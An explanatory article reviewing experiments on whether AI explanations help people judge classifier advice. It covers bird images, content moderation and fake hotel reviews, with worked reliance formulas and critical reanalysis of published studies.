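# Do explanations help people use AI advice? Experiments in image classification, content moderation and deception detection

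## What the experiments measure and how

Classifiers are AI systems that sort things into categories. For example, they can sort bird photos by species, hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and online comments into acceptable and toxic. A classifier can often supply an explanation with its answer, which in this research means anything on the screen meant to convey why the AI gave that answer. Designers add explanations mostly because a person makes the final decision. A moderator, for instance, decides whether a comment stays up, and the AI only advises. Researchers have run controlled experiments, mostly online, with several thousand people to test whether explanations improve such decisions.

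In one trial from *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), a participant who has already met Sam, a cartoon robot that stands for the AI, sees a short dictionary definition of "lorikeet" and three sample photos. The next screen shows a new photo of a bird, Sam's label ("lorikeet"), a confidence score and, for some participants, a heatmap that shades the parts of the photo that counted most for the label. The participant then answers yes or no to whether Sam is right. The correct answer is no, because the bird is a bee-eater. Each participant answers 40 questions like this. This is an accept-or-reject task, which means participants judge the AI's label without having to supply their own.

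Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, describe the hope that people will grow sceptical when an explanation doesn't make sense. If the heatmap for "lorikeet" shaded a branch and left out the bird, most people would hesitate. But the heatmap in this trial shades the bird, as it would for a correct label, and a participant may take it as a sign that Sam is competent. Bansal and colleagues point to older psychological findings that people agree more with a claim once someone explains it, even if the explanation is wrong. In that case, people accept more labels, both correct and incorrect.

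Explanations can also raise acceptance by helping people see that the AI is right. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) imagine a child who has only ever seen big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. An AI labels it "dog" and highlights the part of the picture that led to the label, and the child notices that the animal has a dog's features. So we can't tell whether a rise in agreement is an improvement until we know whether the labels people have started to accept are correct.

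### Forms of explanation

A saliency map, or heatmap, shades the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's answer. Grad-CAM is a common method for computing one. The viewer can see where those parts are but has to work out what about them mattered. The equivalent for text is highlighted words. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, the highlighting also showed which answer each word pushed the AI toward and, in three grades, how strongly.

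Example-based explanations show training examples similar to the case at hand. For the bee-eater, Nguyen and colleagues showed some participants the three most similar lorikeet photos from the AI's training data. Lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack, so the comparison can expose the mistake. Some classifiers match small patches from training images to regions of the new photo. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two of these, one of which needs ten patches to explain a single prediction.

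A concept explanation is a list of named features that the AI did or did not detect. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that computes its answer from such a list. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) showed people a photo of a sparrow next to six boxes with names such as "striped chest" and "white throat". A box was blue if the AI had detected the feature and grey if it had not. A participant can check each box against the photo, which is harder to do with a heatmap.

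Free-text explanations justify the answer in a sentence or two. Bansal and colleagues prepared these by hand for questions from the American law school admission test, because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones. Language models now routinely write such text.

### Comparison groups

Suppose people working alone spot 55% of fake reviews, and people with an AI that labels each review and highlights suspicious words spot 70%. The label alone could account for the improvement, because if the AI is right 87% of the time, anyone who copies its answers will do better. To measure what the explanation adds, an experiment needs a third group, the label-only condition, in which people see the AI's answer without an explanation. Comparing this group with people working alone shows the value of the advice, and comparing it with people who see both the label and the explanation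 shows the added value of the explanation.

Bogani and colleagues used four groups: no support, label only, label with concepts, and label with concepts that participants could switch on and off to see how the prediction changed. Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of seeing an explanation from the effect of interacting with it.

Experiments differ in what they show the "label only" group. *PCNN* (2023), a bird experiment with the same robot, pairs the label "Painted Bunting" with a confidence of 10% in one trial and "Tropical Kingbird" with 100% in another. Participants can learn a good deal from such numbers before looking at any explanation, so Bansal and colleagues gave the confidence score to their label-only group too, as did Nguyen and colleagues. This makes it harder for explanations to show a benefit, but the comparison is fairer because most classifiers produce a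 confidence score anyway.

As a kind of placebo, Nguyen and colleagues also showed one group heatmaps from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a photo and has no connection to the classifier. If these heatmaps help people as much as the real ones, any benefit doesn't come from information about the AI.

Researchers can also make the comparison within a single decision. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that reveals the prediction first and the explanation afterward, so they can observe the effect of each on the same person.

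### Participants

Most participants are crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Researchers acknowledged this as a limitation in half of the 22.

Some experiments deliberately use a subject that participants know little about. Kim and colleagues chose bird species because few lay people can tell them apart, so participants can't ignore the explanation and answer from memory. Fine-grained classification, the task of telling apart classes that look alike, is useful for this reason. But a person who knows nothing about sparrows has little to check an explanation against, and results from such people may not carry over to ornithologists, or to radiologists, who are closer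 to the users that designers have in mind.

Crowd workers earn more per hour if they rush, so researchers pay for accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues added 12 cents per correct answer to a base payment of 5.83 euros. Bansal and colleagues designed an extra bonus that nobody could earn by copying the AI. In their review tasks, the AI was right 84% of the time, and the bonus started above 90% accuracy.

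Researchers also filter out people who don't pay attention, sometimes with a question as simple as what colour grass is. Nguyen and colleagues included 10 easy trials among the 40 and dropped anyone who missed more than two of them in the dog experiment, or any of them in the everyday-objects experiment. Bogani and colleagues used two attention checks and also dropped people who left the browser tab more than three times. Of 551 people in their sparrow experiment, 342 remained. A loss that large is worth examining because random assignment balances the groups only at the start. If a complicated screen drives away different kinds of people than a simple one does, the remaining groups are no longer alike.

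Nearly all the comparisons between explanations use a between-subjects design, in which the researchers randomly assign each participant to only one condition. Showing the same person several kinds of explanation would complicate the training and force the person to keep switching. The drawback of one condition per person is that differences between people make differences between conditions harder to detect, especially in small groups. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore means much less in a small experiment than in a large one. Nguyen and colleagues had 30 people in their label-only group for everyday objects, and their individual accuracies had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. A difference between two such groups has to reach roughly 4 points to be statistically significant. Bansal and colleagues had about 100 people per group and a standard deviation of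 about 5 points on beer reviews, which lowers the threshold to about 1.4 points.

The experiments also differ in feedback. Bansal and colleagues told people after every review whether they had been right, so over the 50 reviews participants could learn where the AI tends to fail. Bogani and colleagues gave no feedback, because in real use people often don't find out whether they were right.

### Team accuracy

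Team accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct when people see the AI's output. Agreement with the AI is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Several papers call agreement "trust", but Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, an attitude that researchers measure with questionnaires, from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, a person can follow a bank adviser's recommendation without trusting the adviser.

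Agreement becomes informative once researchers split it by whether the AI is right. Following the AI when it is wrong is overreliance. Rejecting it when it is right is underreliance. Let p be the AI's accuracy on the cases in the experiment, a the agreement when the AI is right, and b the agreement when it is wrong. In a two-way choice (fake or genuine, accept or reject), anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI is automatically correct, so

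team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

The rate of overreliance is b and the rate of underreliance is 1 − a. If someone can't tell good advice from bad, a equals b, so the gap a − b is a simple measure of how well people tell them apart.

If an AI is right in 87% of cases (p = 0.87) and, without explanations, people follow it in 80% of the cases where it is right (a) and 75% of the cases where it is wrong (b), team accuracy is 0.87 × 0.80 + 0.13 × 0.25, or 72.9%. If explanations raise a to 0.90 and b to 0.88, team accuracy becomes 0.87 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.12, or 79.9%. A paper could honestly report this seven-point gain as evidence that explanations improved decisions. Yet the gap between a and b has shrunk from five points to two, so people are worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Team accuracy rose because people agreed more often with an AI that is usually right.

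Now give the same people an AI with p = 0.5. Team accuracy starts at 52.5% and falls to 51%. Neither the people nor the explanations have changed, and the conclusion has flipped. (For this particular shift the break-even point is p = 0.13/0.23, or about 57%.)

In a 2025 article on reliance and decision quality, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues prove the general version. If people follow the AI at the same rate A whether it is right or wrong, their expected accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·A, where p is the AI's accuracy. When the AI is right more than half the time, following it more often raises people's expected accuracy even if they cannot tell when it is right, but never above the AI's own accuracy.

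How often people agree with the AI is also, on its own, a poor guide to how well they use its advice. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows it in 7 cases out of 10. The person's accuracy is 100% if they follow the 7 correct recommendations, but 40% if they follow all 3 wrong ones and reject 3 correct ones.

A recent experiment shows why it matters to separate results for right advice from results for wrong advice. One common definition of appropriate reliance, given in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7%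 with them, a difference well within what chance could produce, and the effect of explanations on following the AI did not measurably depend on whether the AI was right. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people got better at spotting bad advice.

### How often the AI is right is a design choice

Researchers rarely show participants a natural mix of cases, because with an accurate classifier each participant would see too few of the errors that researchers want to study. They choose the cases instead, and that choice sets p. The table applies the shift from the worked example (a up by 10 points, b up by 13) to the mix of cases in four experiments. The figures in the last column are calculated from that shift and are not experimental results.

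| Experiment | AI's accuracy on its usual test cases | AI's accuracy on the cases shown | Change in team accuracy from the same shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen and colleagues, everyday objects | 73% | 33% | −5.3 points |
| Schemmer and colleagues, hotel reviews | 86% | 50% | −1.5 points |
| Bogani and colleagues, emails | 92% | 80% | +5.4 points |
| Bogani and colleagues, sparrows | 81% | 80% | +5.4 points |

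The 33% is by design, since the study used equal numbers of photos that the classifier labels correctly, photos that it gets wrong, and photos with tiny alterations designed to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues also re-weighted their results for unaltered photos to estimate what would happen with the usual mix. This is good practice because the same behaviour can produce different overall results under the two mixes, and readers can see both.

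Most of the classifiers in these experiments date from about 2015 to 2020 and are weaker than today's. This difference is less important because the experiments study how people respond to advice that is sometimes wrong, and the researchers decide how often it is wrong. In 7 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers simulated the AI.

Complementary performance means that the team is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone, so it also depends on the AI's accuracy. In the worked example, explanations raised people's accuracy from 72.9% to 79.9%, still below the 87% the AI would have scored alone. To beat the AI, people must catch more AI errors than they reject correct answers, so (1 − p)(1 − b) must exceed p(1 − a). At p = 0.87, even someone who catches every error must reject less than about 15% of the correct answers.

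Bansal and colleagues listed eight earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help and found complementary performance in none of them. In a typical case, people guessing others' income bracket scored 65% alone and 73% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 75%. When either the person or the AI is much more accurate than the other, the pair has little room to beat the better one. So Bansal and colleagues chose reviews on which the AI's accuracy was close to that of the average participant.

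"The AI alone" also needs a definition. In an accept-or-reject task, the simplest version accepts every label. Nguyen and colleagues used a version that rejects any label below a confidence threshold, which raises the AI's score on everyday objects from about 73% to 81%. A team that scores between those two figures beats the simplest version but not the one with the threshold.

### When people answer before they see the advice

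Agreement between a participant and the AI doesn't show that the advice had any effect. If both call a review fake, the participant might have given the same answer without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice, then let the person revise. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), this "judge-advisor" set-up comes from older research on human advice. The simplest measure it allows is the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their first answer to the AI's.

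Each case now has three parts (first answer, advice, final answer), and each part is right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues drop the four in which the first answer already matches the AI's. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, put it, nobody can infer from those whether the person relied on the AI or just held the same opinion. Four outcomes remain:

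| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these into two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct AI reliance among cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct self-reliance among cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Both ratios are 1 for someone who uses advice perfectly. An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the AI should raise the first ratio and lower the second.

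Suppose a person judges 16 reviews and the AI is right on 8 of them. On those 8, the person's first answer is wrong four times, and the person switches to the AI's answer once, so relative AI reliance is 1/4. On the other 8, the first answer is right four times, and the person sticks to it three times, so relative self-reliance is 3/4. The person's final answer matches the AI's wrong answer in 5 of these 8 cases, so the plain over-reliance rate b is 62.5%. But the person had already made the same mistake unaided in four of those five cases, and the advice caused only one error. The plain rate b therefore includes errors that the advice didn't cause, which the table's narrow sense of over-reliance excludes.

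The two-step procedure also has drawbacks. Each ratio is based on only a few cases per person, four in this example. People who have just committed to an answer may also be less willing to adopt the AI's label than people who see it from the start, so the procedure itself could lower reliance. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used it at least once. The accept-or-reject tasks with birds and dogs can't use it, because the person has no label to judge until the AI supplies one. For those experiments, a and b are the best measures.

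## Spotting fake hotel reviews with highlighted words

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to judge whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. Without help, the workers were right 51.1% of the time, close to chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. When people saw the AI's answer, highlighting the words that counted most for it raised their accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words also made people follow the AI more often, so it is not easy to tell what the highlighting did.

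### The reviews and the classifier

To score people on this task, researchers need reviews they know are fake. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid 400 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to write fake reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels. The workers were told to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, positive review for a travel site. For comparison, the researchers took five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, removed those by first-time reviewers (which are more likely to be fake), and picked 400 of similar length to the fakes. Ott, Cardie and Hancock, in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*, later added genuine negative reviews and fake ones of the kind a business might commission against a competitor, bringing the collection to 800 genuine and 800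 fake reviews.

The fake and genuine reviews differ in more than honesty. Travellers wrote the genuine reviews, while people paid a dollar per review wrote the fakes. The genuine negative reviews also came from six websites, according to the description of the *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022). A classifier can use any of these differences, including those unrelated to lying.

In the classifier that Ott and colleagues trained, "my husband", "vacation", "luxury" and "Chicago" were among the strongest signs of a fake review, and "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location" were among the strongest signs of a genuine one. The spatial words make some sense, since it is hard to describe the layout of a room you have never seen. The personal pronouns are more surprising, because earlier research had found that liars say "I" less. Ott and colleagues guessed that the writers of the fake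 reviews mentioned themselves to seem more credible. A reader relying on common sense is unlikely to find "my" suspicious.

Three students who judged 160 of the reviews scored 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1%. One of them called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, although half were. Ott and colleagues had first tried crowd workers but stopped using them because some seemed to answer at random without reading. Lai and Tan did use crowd workers, so their 51.1% may be a little lower than an attentive reader's score.

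Fake reviews have also changed since 2011. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), neither people nor machines could tell AI-written product reviews from human ones. Lai and Tan's classifier would be unreliable on such reviews, though its advice on the older ones is still usually right.

That classifier is linear, which makes it easy to explain. It ignores word order and gives every word a fixed weight, positive for one answer and negative for the other. It adds the weights of the words in a review to a constant, and the sign of the total decides the answer. Lai and Tan trained it on 80% of the reviews and kept the other 320 for the experiment. To explain an answer, they picked the ten words in the review with the largest weights, regardless of sign.

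### Nine levels of help

In one condition, participants saw these ten words highlighted in a single colour. In another, they saw a heatmap, with the same words in blue, darker for larger weights. Neither display showed whether a word counted toward "fake" or "genuine", because ten words that mostly counted toward "fake" would give the answer away. So "my" and "bathroom" could both appear in dark blue even though one counted toward a fake and the other against it. A third group got an example-based explanation, which showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data.

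These three groups did not see the AI's answer, but five others did. One of the five saw only the answer, and the other four also saw either the two similar reviews, the heatmap, a heatmap on randomly chosen words, or a statement that the AI "has an accuracy of approximately 87%". The ninth group had no help.

Each condition had 80 Mechanical Turk workers, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews and an attention check. That gave five judgements of every test review in every condition. Workers earned 5 cents per review, plus a bonus of 2 cents for each correct answer. Guessing would earn a bonus of 20 cents on average and copying every label would earn about 35 cents, so copying was the best-paid strategy available to most people.

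| What participants saw | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and label | 61.9% |
| Review, label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Review, label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Review, label and the statement of 87% accuracy | 74.6% |

The three kinds of explanation without a label helped only slightly. The gains were statistically significant for the two kinds of highlighting but not for the similar reviews. Much of the gain from highlighting may have come from the practice session, in which one of the fakes contained many highlighted instances of "my". One participant reported looking for the same pattern afterward. Lai and Tan suspected that highlighting would not have helped without that practice, and suggested tutorials, which later experiments tried.

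The label improved accuracy much more, and adding an explanation improved it further. But no group came close to the 87% that anyone could have reached by copying the label. Participants also judged their own ability poorly. A former hotel manager who had read many guests' comment cards expected to get between 11 and 15 reviews right, but got 10.

### Random words and a coin-flip AI

Lai and Tan measured agreement with the AI, which they call trust, in the five groups that saw labels. People's answers matched the AI's 78.7% of the time with the heatmap and 73.4% with the random heatmap, both significantly higher than with the label alone. The random highlights contained no information about the review or the classifier, and only made it look as if the AI had reasons.

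The 5-point difference between the real and the random heatmap was also statistically significant (p < 0.001). Lai and Tan take this as evidence that people benefited from the real one "beyond 'the placebo effect'". They could be right, but the real heatmap may simply have looked more convincing, since it would often highlight words like "luxury" and "husband", while a random one would often highlight words like "the" and "was". The difference shows that people noticed which words the AI highlighted, but not that they used them to catch the AI's mistakes.

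In a second test, Lai and Tan told further groups that the AI was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, while keeping the labels the same. They don't recommend doing this in practice, since the statements are false. An AI that is right 50% of the time on a two-way question is no better than guessing, so participants who believed that figure should have ignored the labels. Participants agreed with the AI only slightly less often as the stated accuracy fell. Those told "50%" still agreed with it significantly more often than those who saw no figure, so almost any figure seems to have made the AI look more credible.

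The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added to the statement that the AI "is correct 5 out of 10 times". Agreement dropped by about 10% and accuracy by about 7% compared with the plain "50%" statement, which left both statistically indistinguishable from the label-only group. Research on risk communication had already found that people handle "5 out of 10" better than "50%". This group's accuracy was still closer to the label-only group's 62% than to the 51% people achieved unaided, so it hadn't discarded the advice.

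Treating this last result as a success is somewhat odd. The AI was right 87% of the time, so the people who better understood the false statement got more answers wrong. In this experiment, anything that makes people follow the AI improves their score, including random highlights and meaningless numbers.

### How much of the gain was agreement

The formulas for team accuracy can quantify this. The figures in this part are calculations from the averages that Lai and Tan published, except where they give a significance test.

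The heatmap group followed the AI 78.7% of the time and was 72.5% accurate. If they had followed it at that same rate whether it was right or wrong, their expected accuracy would have been 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.787, or 71.2%. Their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, whatever its source, therefore added 1.3 percentage points.

The relevant comparison for the explanation is with the label-only group, and accuracy was 10.6 points higher with the heatmap. The label-only group's accuracy was 61.9%, which people would reach by agreeing with the AI about 66% of the time, whether or not it was right. If that group could spot any wrong labels, it agreed with the AI less often than that. The heatmap therefore raised agreement by at least 12 or 13 points, which alone accounts for at least 9.3 of the 10.6 points. The rest could come from people getting better at telling right labels from wrong ones,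 or from chance.

The same averages show that people in the heatmap group followed the AI in about 79% of the cases where it was right (a) and 74% of the cases where it was wrong (b). Per 100 reviews, they rejected about 18 of the AI's correct labels and three or four of its wrong ones.

It helps to write team accuracy so that agreement and discrimination appear as separate terms. With A for overall agreement and p for the AI's accuracy, some algebra gives

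team accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·A + 2p(1 − p)·(a − b)

At p = 0.87, ten more points of agreement add 7.4 points of accuracy, while ten more points of discrimination (a − b) add only 2.3. An explanation that made people much better at spotting errors would therefore barely change measured accuracy, and one that made them a bit more compliant would look like a clear improvement. Researchers studying toxic comments later objected to experiments with very accurate AIs for this reason.

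Lai and Tan found some evidence that people could tell correct labels from incorrect ones. In all five groups with labels, people followed correct labels more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in the group with the stated accuracy (p < 0.001) and the group with the random heatmap (p = 0.015). It was not significant with the real heatmap. Random highlights can't help anyone recognise a wrong label, so the difference in the random heatmap group must have come from reading the reviews or from luck.

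The test was also weak because the AI was so accurate that each group judged only about 208 wrong labels, compared with almost 1,400 right ones. Even if we treat those judgements as independent, the gap between a and b would have to be about 6 points to reach significance, and in the heatmap group it was between 5 and 6. So the experiment gives no good reason to think that real heatmaps help people more than random ones, but it can't rule out that they help a little.

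Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data with a different method in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and came to a similar view of the design. They compared people with an ideal decision-maker who has both a person's own judgement and the AI's, and who always knows which is more likely to be right. They divided people's loss relative to this ideal into two parts: reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

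For the hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker did only slightly better than the AI alone, because people's judgements contain so little information about which reviews are fake. In every condition, participants did worse than they would have done by following the AI. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

They also found that reliance loss was similar with the heatmap and the stated accuracy, but that discrimination loss was smaller with the stated accuracy. This fits the significance tests. Lai and Tan report that the two groups agreed with the AI about equally often. If the rate was 78.7% in both, the stated-accuracy group's 74.6% accuracy implies a gap between a and b of about 15 points, against 5 or 6 with the heatmap. It's hard to see why stating the accuracy would lead to a larger gap. Guo and colleagues suggest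 that the 87% figure gave people some information about how the AI's answers relate to the truth. But the figure was the same for every review, so people couldn't have used it to tell which labels were wrong. Perhaps people who knew that the AI was good disagreed with it only when they felt sure about a review.

Another reanalysis shows how poorly participants judged the reviews without advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which nobody sees any advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across ten datasets, including medical diagnoses and Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's answer. It was also more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, and less accurate in three. All three used the hotel reviews, where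 the tiebreaker's accuracy was close to chance.

### Asking for people's own answers first

Schemmer and colleagues ran an experiment on the same kind of reviews, in which the AI was right on exactly half of the reviews shown. At p = 0.5, the middle term of the formula above is zero, so blindly agreeing more often does not improve accuracy. People can gain from the AI only by telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

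They assigned 200 people on Prolific to see either the AI's label alone or the label with highlighted words, and analysed data from 199 of them. Each person judged 16 reviews: four fakes the AI had recognised, four fakes it had missed, four genuine reviews it had classified correctly and four genuine reviews it had called fake. Two reviews in each group of four were positive. People first answered without the AI's advice, then saw it and could revise their answers. Nobody learned how accurate the AI was. The highlighting came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word influenced a single answer from the AI. Unlike Lai and Tan's highlighting, it showed whether each word counted towards "fake" or "genuine".

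| | Label only | Label and highlighted words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and their own was wrong | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong and their own was right | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Correct first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The first row shows what Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance, which rose by 9 points with explanations, right at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). The second row is 100% minus relative self-reliance, which they report as 71.9% and 69.5%. That change was not significant (p = 0.54). They conclude that explanations helped people accept good advice without making them accept more bad advice. They argue that if people had only become more compliant, self-reliance would also have fallen significantly.

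With only 199 people, the study gives that argument weak support. Judging by the test Schemmer and colleagues report, the data are compatible with a fall in self-reliance of up to about 10 points, which would cancel out the improvement in the first row. A better test is whether the gap between the two rows widened. Without explanations, the gap was 1.5 points. People kept their first answer about 70% of the time whether the AI was right or not, so the high self-reliance in this group was mostly stubbornness, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret it as an ability to recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the gap widened to 8.3 points, as one would hope, but the standard error of that change is about 6 points, nearly as large as the change itself.

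The accuracy results are also inconclusive. Between their first and final answers, people with explanations improved by 2.5 points, while people without them got 1.6 points worse, a significant difference (p = 0.02). But part of this difference arose because the group with explanations happened to be less accurate at the start, before seeing any advice. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

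Schemmer and colleagues also looked at why explanations might work. Both groups reported the same trust in the AI on a questionnaire (about 4.4 on a 7-point scale), so the explanations changed what people did without changing their stated trust. They attribute part of the effect to confidence, saying that people who saw explanations felt surer after the advice. This part of the paper is hard to rely on, because its table shows that average confidence rose more with the label alone (0.19 points) than with explanations (0.06 points).

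This result is more encouraging for explanations than Lai and Tan's, because the experiment was designed so that people wouldn't do better just by following the advice. But the result is weak, and not all experiments that use the same two ratios have found the same thing. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), compared with highlighting the important features, explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice, but also less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. We would expect this if explanations mainly persuade people to follow advice, whether or not it is correct.

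### Replacing highlighted words with written reasons

Highlighting words is a poor fit for fake reviews because people don't judge reviews word by word. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they decide whether a review is credible. The interviewees talked about whether the reviewer described real experiences, whether the story was coherent, whether the emotions seemed plausible and what the reviewer's motives might be. The word "my" highlighted in blue has little to do with these criteria, even if the classifier used it.

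Naveed and colleagues therefore had a language model write explanations in terms of those cues, and asked 166 people to compare them with highlighted words. People rated the written explanations better on several qualities, including how understandable, satisfying and persuasive they were and how well they supported a decision. But persuasiveness is an advantage only when the AI is right, and the comparison didn't measure whether people made better decisions.

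Written reasons can also have less to do with how the classifier reached its answer than highlighted words do. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), another experiment with genuine and deceptive reviews, the researchers gave ChatGPT a verdict on a review and asked it to explain that verdict in under 50 words. A language model can justify a wrong verdict as easily as a right one, whereas Lai and Tan's heatmap at least came from the weights that produced the answer.

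## Teaching people a model's cues before they judge reviews

In the hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a strong sign of a fake, but it isn't obvious why. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, give the plausible explanation that people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. Someone who sees "Chicago" shaded can't learn this from the shading, and may reasonably think that any guest would use the word. Lai and colleagues therefore tried teaching people the classifier's cues before they judged any reviews. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied a similar puzzle in another task, where a word that sounds like a complaint often appears in phrases like "no problems".

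Lai and colleagues expect explanations to matter more for some classifiers than for others. In "emulating" tasks, such as object recognition, people supply the correct answers and the AI learns to imitate them. People need little help with these tasks, so explanations are mostly useful to developers looking for faults in the AI. In "discovering" tasks, the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Examples are predicting whether a defendant will commit a crime on bail and detecting whether a reviewer really stayed at the hotel. A classifier can then find patterns that people don't know, so people could learn something from an explanation, though they also have little to check it against. The two kinds of task are ends of a scale, since a novice can still learn from a classifier that imitates experts.

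### Written rules and selected examples

One kind of tutorial was a list of six rules that Lai and colleagues paraphrased from research papers on fake reviews. According to the rules, fake reviews focus on things other than the hotel ("husband", "vacation"), are more emotional, and contain more verbs, more superlatives and more phrases like "what a lovely day". Genuine reviews are more concrete, especially about space ("small", "bathroom"). Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the list.

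The other kind used ten reviews from the AI's training data. Participants judged each review themselves, then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and the ten words with the largest weights. Words that counted toward "fake" were red, and words that counted toward "genuine" were green. In one review the red words included "chicago", "my" and "will", and the green words were "on", "that" and "very". A caption gave the meaning of each colour, but not the reason each word counted toward that answer.

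The AI happened to be right on all ten examples, so participants practised only on reviews where its cues pointed to the correct answer. That is poor preparation for catching its mistakes. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that tutorials should also show a model's weaknesses.

They compared three ways of choosing the ten examples. The simplest was to pick them at random. SP-LIME, an existing method, looks for a set that covers as many important words as possible. It first computes the overall importance of each word j,

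I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

where W_ij is the word's importance in training review i, or zero if it is not among that review's ten highlighted words. It then looks for the ten reviews whose highlighted words have the largest total importance, counting each word once. After one example with "Chicago", a second gets no credit for that word, so the method favours reviews with new cues. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the method adds one review at a time, always the one that increases the total most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total.

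Lai and colleagues designed the third method around spaced repetition, the finding that people remember material better when they see it again after a gap. The method counts a word only if it appears in two examples at least three places apart, such as the second and the fifth. They also tested a tutorial that showed the rules, then ten examples chosen this way, then the rules again.

In a pilot study, 16 engineering graduate students thought aloud as they worked. All eight who had seen the rules remembered and applied a few. Of the twelve who had seen examples, seven relied on memorised words ("My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive"), and all twelve were confused about why the words suggested a review was deceptive or genuine. Some made up theories, for instance that nobody would take the time to write a genuine review of more than five lines.

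### Judging reviews without the AI

Lai and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with 480 Mechanical Turk workers in six groups of 80, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each worker judged 20 reviews and earned $2.50 plus 5 cents per correct answer.

In the first experiment, five groups took different tutorials, one group took none, and nobody had help while judging. All five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group, but their accuracy was only about 60%, compared with 86.3% for the classifier the tutorials were based on. The improvement was statistically significant for the rules alone (p = 0.02) and for random examples (p = 0.007). Lai and colleagues had predicted that selected examples would work better than random ones and that the combined tutorial would work best, but they found no evidence for either prediction.

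The paper concludes that the tutorials were similarly effective, but with 80 people per group and 20 reviews each, two groups had to differ by roughly 5 percentage points to reach significance. Spaced repetition could therefore be a few points better or worse than random selection.

Of the trained participants, 74% said the tutorial had helped, including 90% of those who took the combined tutorial. Random examples got the lowest ratings, but the significance tests imply that they improved accuracy the most, since all the groups were the same size. People's opinion of a tutorial is evidently a poor guide to how much it helps them.

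Lai and colleagues suspected that the gain was small because people couldn't remember so many patterns after a short tutorial. A later test on language models casts some doubt on this. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, asked four models to judge the same collection of reviews, with and without nine written patterns in the prompt. The models didn't have to remember the patterns, but their accuracy rose by only 2 to 5 points, to between 60% and 70%. Perhaps a short list of rules isn't enough. Someone who notices that a review mentions a husband can't weigh that cue against all the other words, as the linear classifier does.

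### Judging reviews with help on the screen

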